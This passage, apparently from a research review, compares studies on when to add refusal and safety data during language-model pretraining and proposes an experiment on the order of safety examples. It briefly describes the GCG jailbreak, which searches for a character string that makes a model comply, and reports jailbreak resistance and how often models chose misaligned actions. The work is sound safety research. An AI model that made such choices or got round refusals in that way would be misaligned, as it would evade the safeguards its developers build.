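In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added safety data. This data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which a harmful request met a refusal. They began adding it at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), after 60% (360 billion) or never. Without it, the models saw only safe text.

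In one version, a special marker also flagged harmful text. This allowed the use of SafeBeam, which writes several continuations in parallel and drops those most likely to produce the marker next. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models, with and without SafeBeam. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
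|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under the GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model that never saw the added safety data was the least safe after pretraining. Removing harmful text therefore protected the model less than explaining why it was harmful. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned the basics of language. SafeBeam instead depends on a strong link between the marker and harmful text, which a model has longer to learn if the marker appears from the start.

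Starting the safety additions early did not noticeably harm general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when they started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% without them. The small advantage of starting at 0% comes mostly from TriviaQA, a factual quiz, where accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 6.0% without the additions. These small models scored so low on several of the other benchmarks that a loss would hardly be visible. With ordinary sampling, starting at 0% or 20% also slightly increased the share of harmless requests the models answered.

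Introducing safety data earlier also meant using more of it, so timing and amount changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that amount cannot explain everything, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. That rules out the idea that more is always better, but a moderate amount might be best regardless of when it is introduced. Testing timing alone would require using the same safety examples at every starting point.

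*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to that design. Its training data includes short first-person comments that judge about 10% of the documents against a written set of values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final phase, called midtraining. All the models then received the same fine-tuning. Adding the comments only in midtraining made the model more resistant to jailbreaks than spreading them throughout. However, only training on the comments from the start improved the models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The advantage over starting late grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text.

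*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found less need for an early start, even for broader behavior. It added about 500 million tokens of synthetic text about AI behavior either throughout training, only in the last 9%, or only in the last 1%. Late insertion had a larger effect on how often the models chose misaligned actions. The two studies therefore disagree about whether values need to be introduced early, but neither gives a developer who mainly wants refusal a strong reason to start at the beginning of training.

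### Combining order with task spread

Only the replay experiment clearly supports mixing safety and general data from the start of fine-tuning. The DPO experiments showed little or no benefit from training on both objectives at once, and the pretraining results often favor adding safety data later. The curriculum experiments did not test the question because they contained no general data. A developer fine-tuning one model on both kinds of data still has good reason to mix them, because a later stage without safety data can undo refusal. This reason does not apply to the beginning of pretraining.

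Nobody has shown whether the best order changes when safety examples cover many task types. A basic test would compare two equal-sized sets of safety examples, one all chat and the other spread over five task types. In separate runs, each set would come before the ordinary task data, after it, or shuffled into it. With three random seeds for each combination, the test would take 18 training runs.

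Every run would need the same ordinary examples, the same number of training tokens and a comparable learning-rate schedule. The schedule matters because the learning rate usually falls toward the end of training, so a late example changes the model less than it would have earlier. Any easy-to-hard order should apply within each task type, so that it doesn't also change the order of the tasks.

The test should measure refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary performance separately for each task type. It should repeat these measurements after further training on one task, such as translation, because the order that looks best at first may not keep its advantage.

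Hsiung and colleagues found that earlier safety data gave less protection if it resembled the later task. Spreading refusals over many tasks may therefore help more when the refusals are shuffled into the task data than when they come first. If so, the gains that Fu and colleagues found by mixing everything together would be a poor guide for developers who train for safety in a separate stage.
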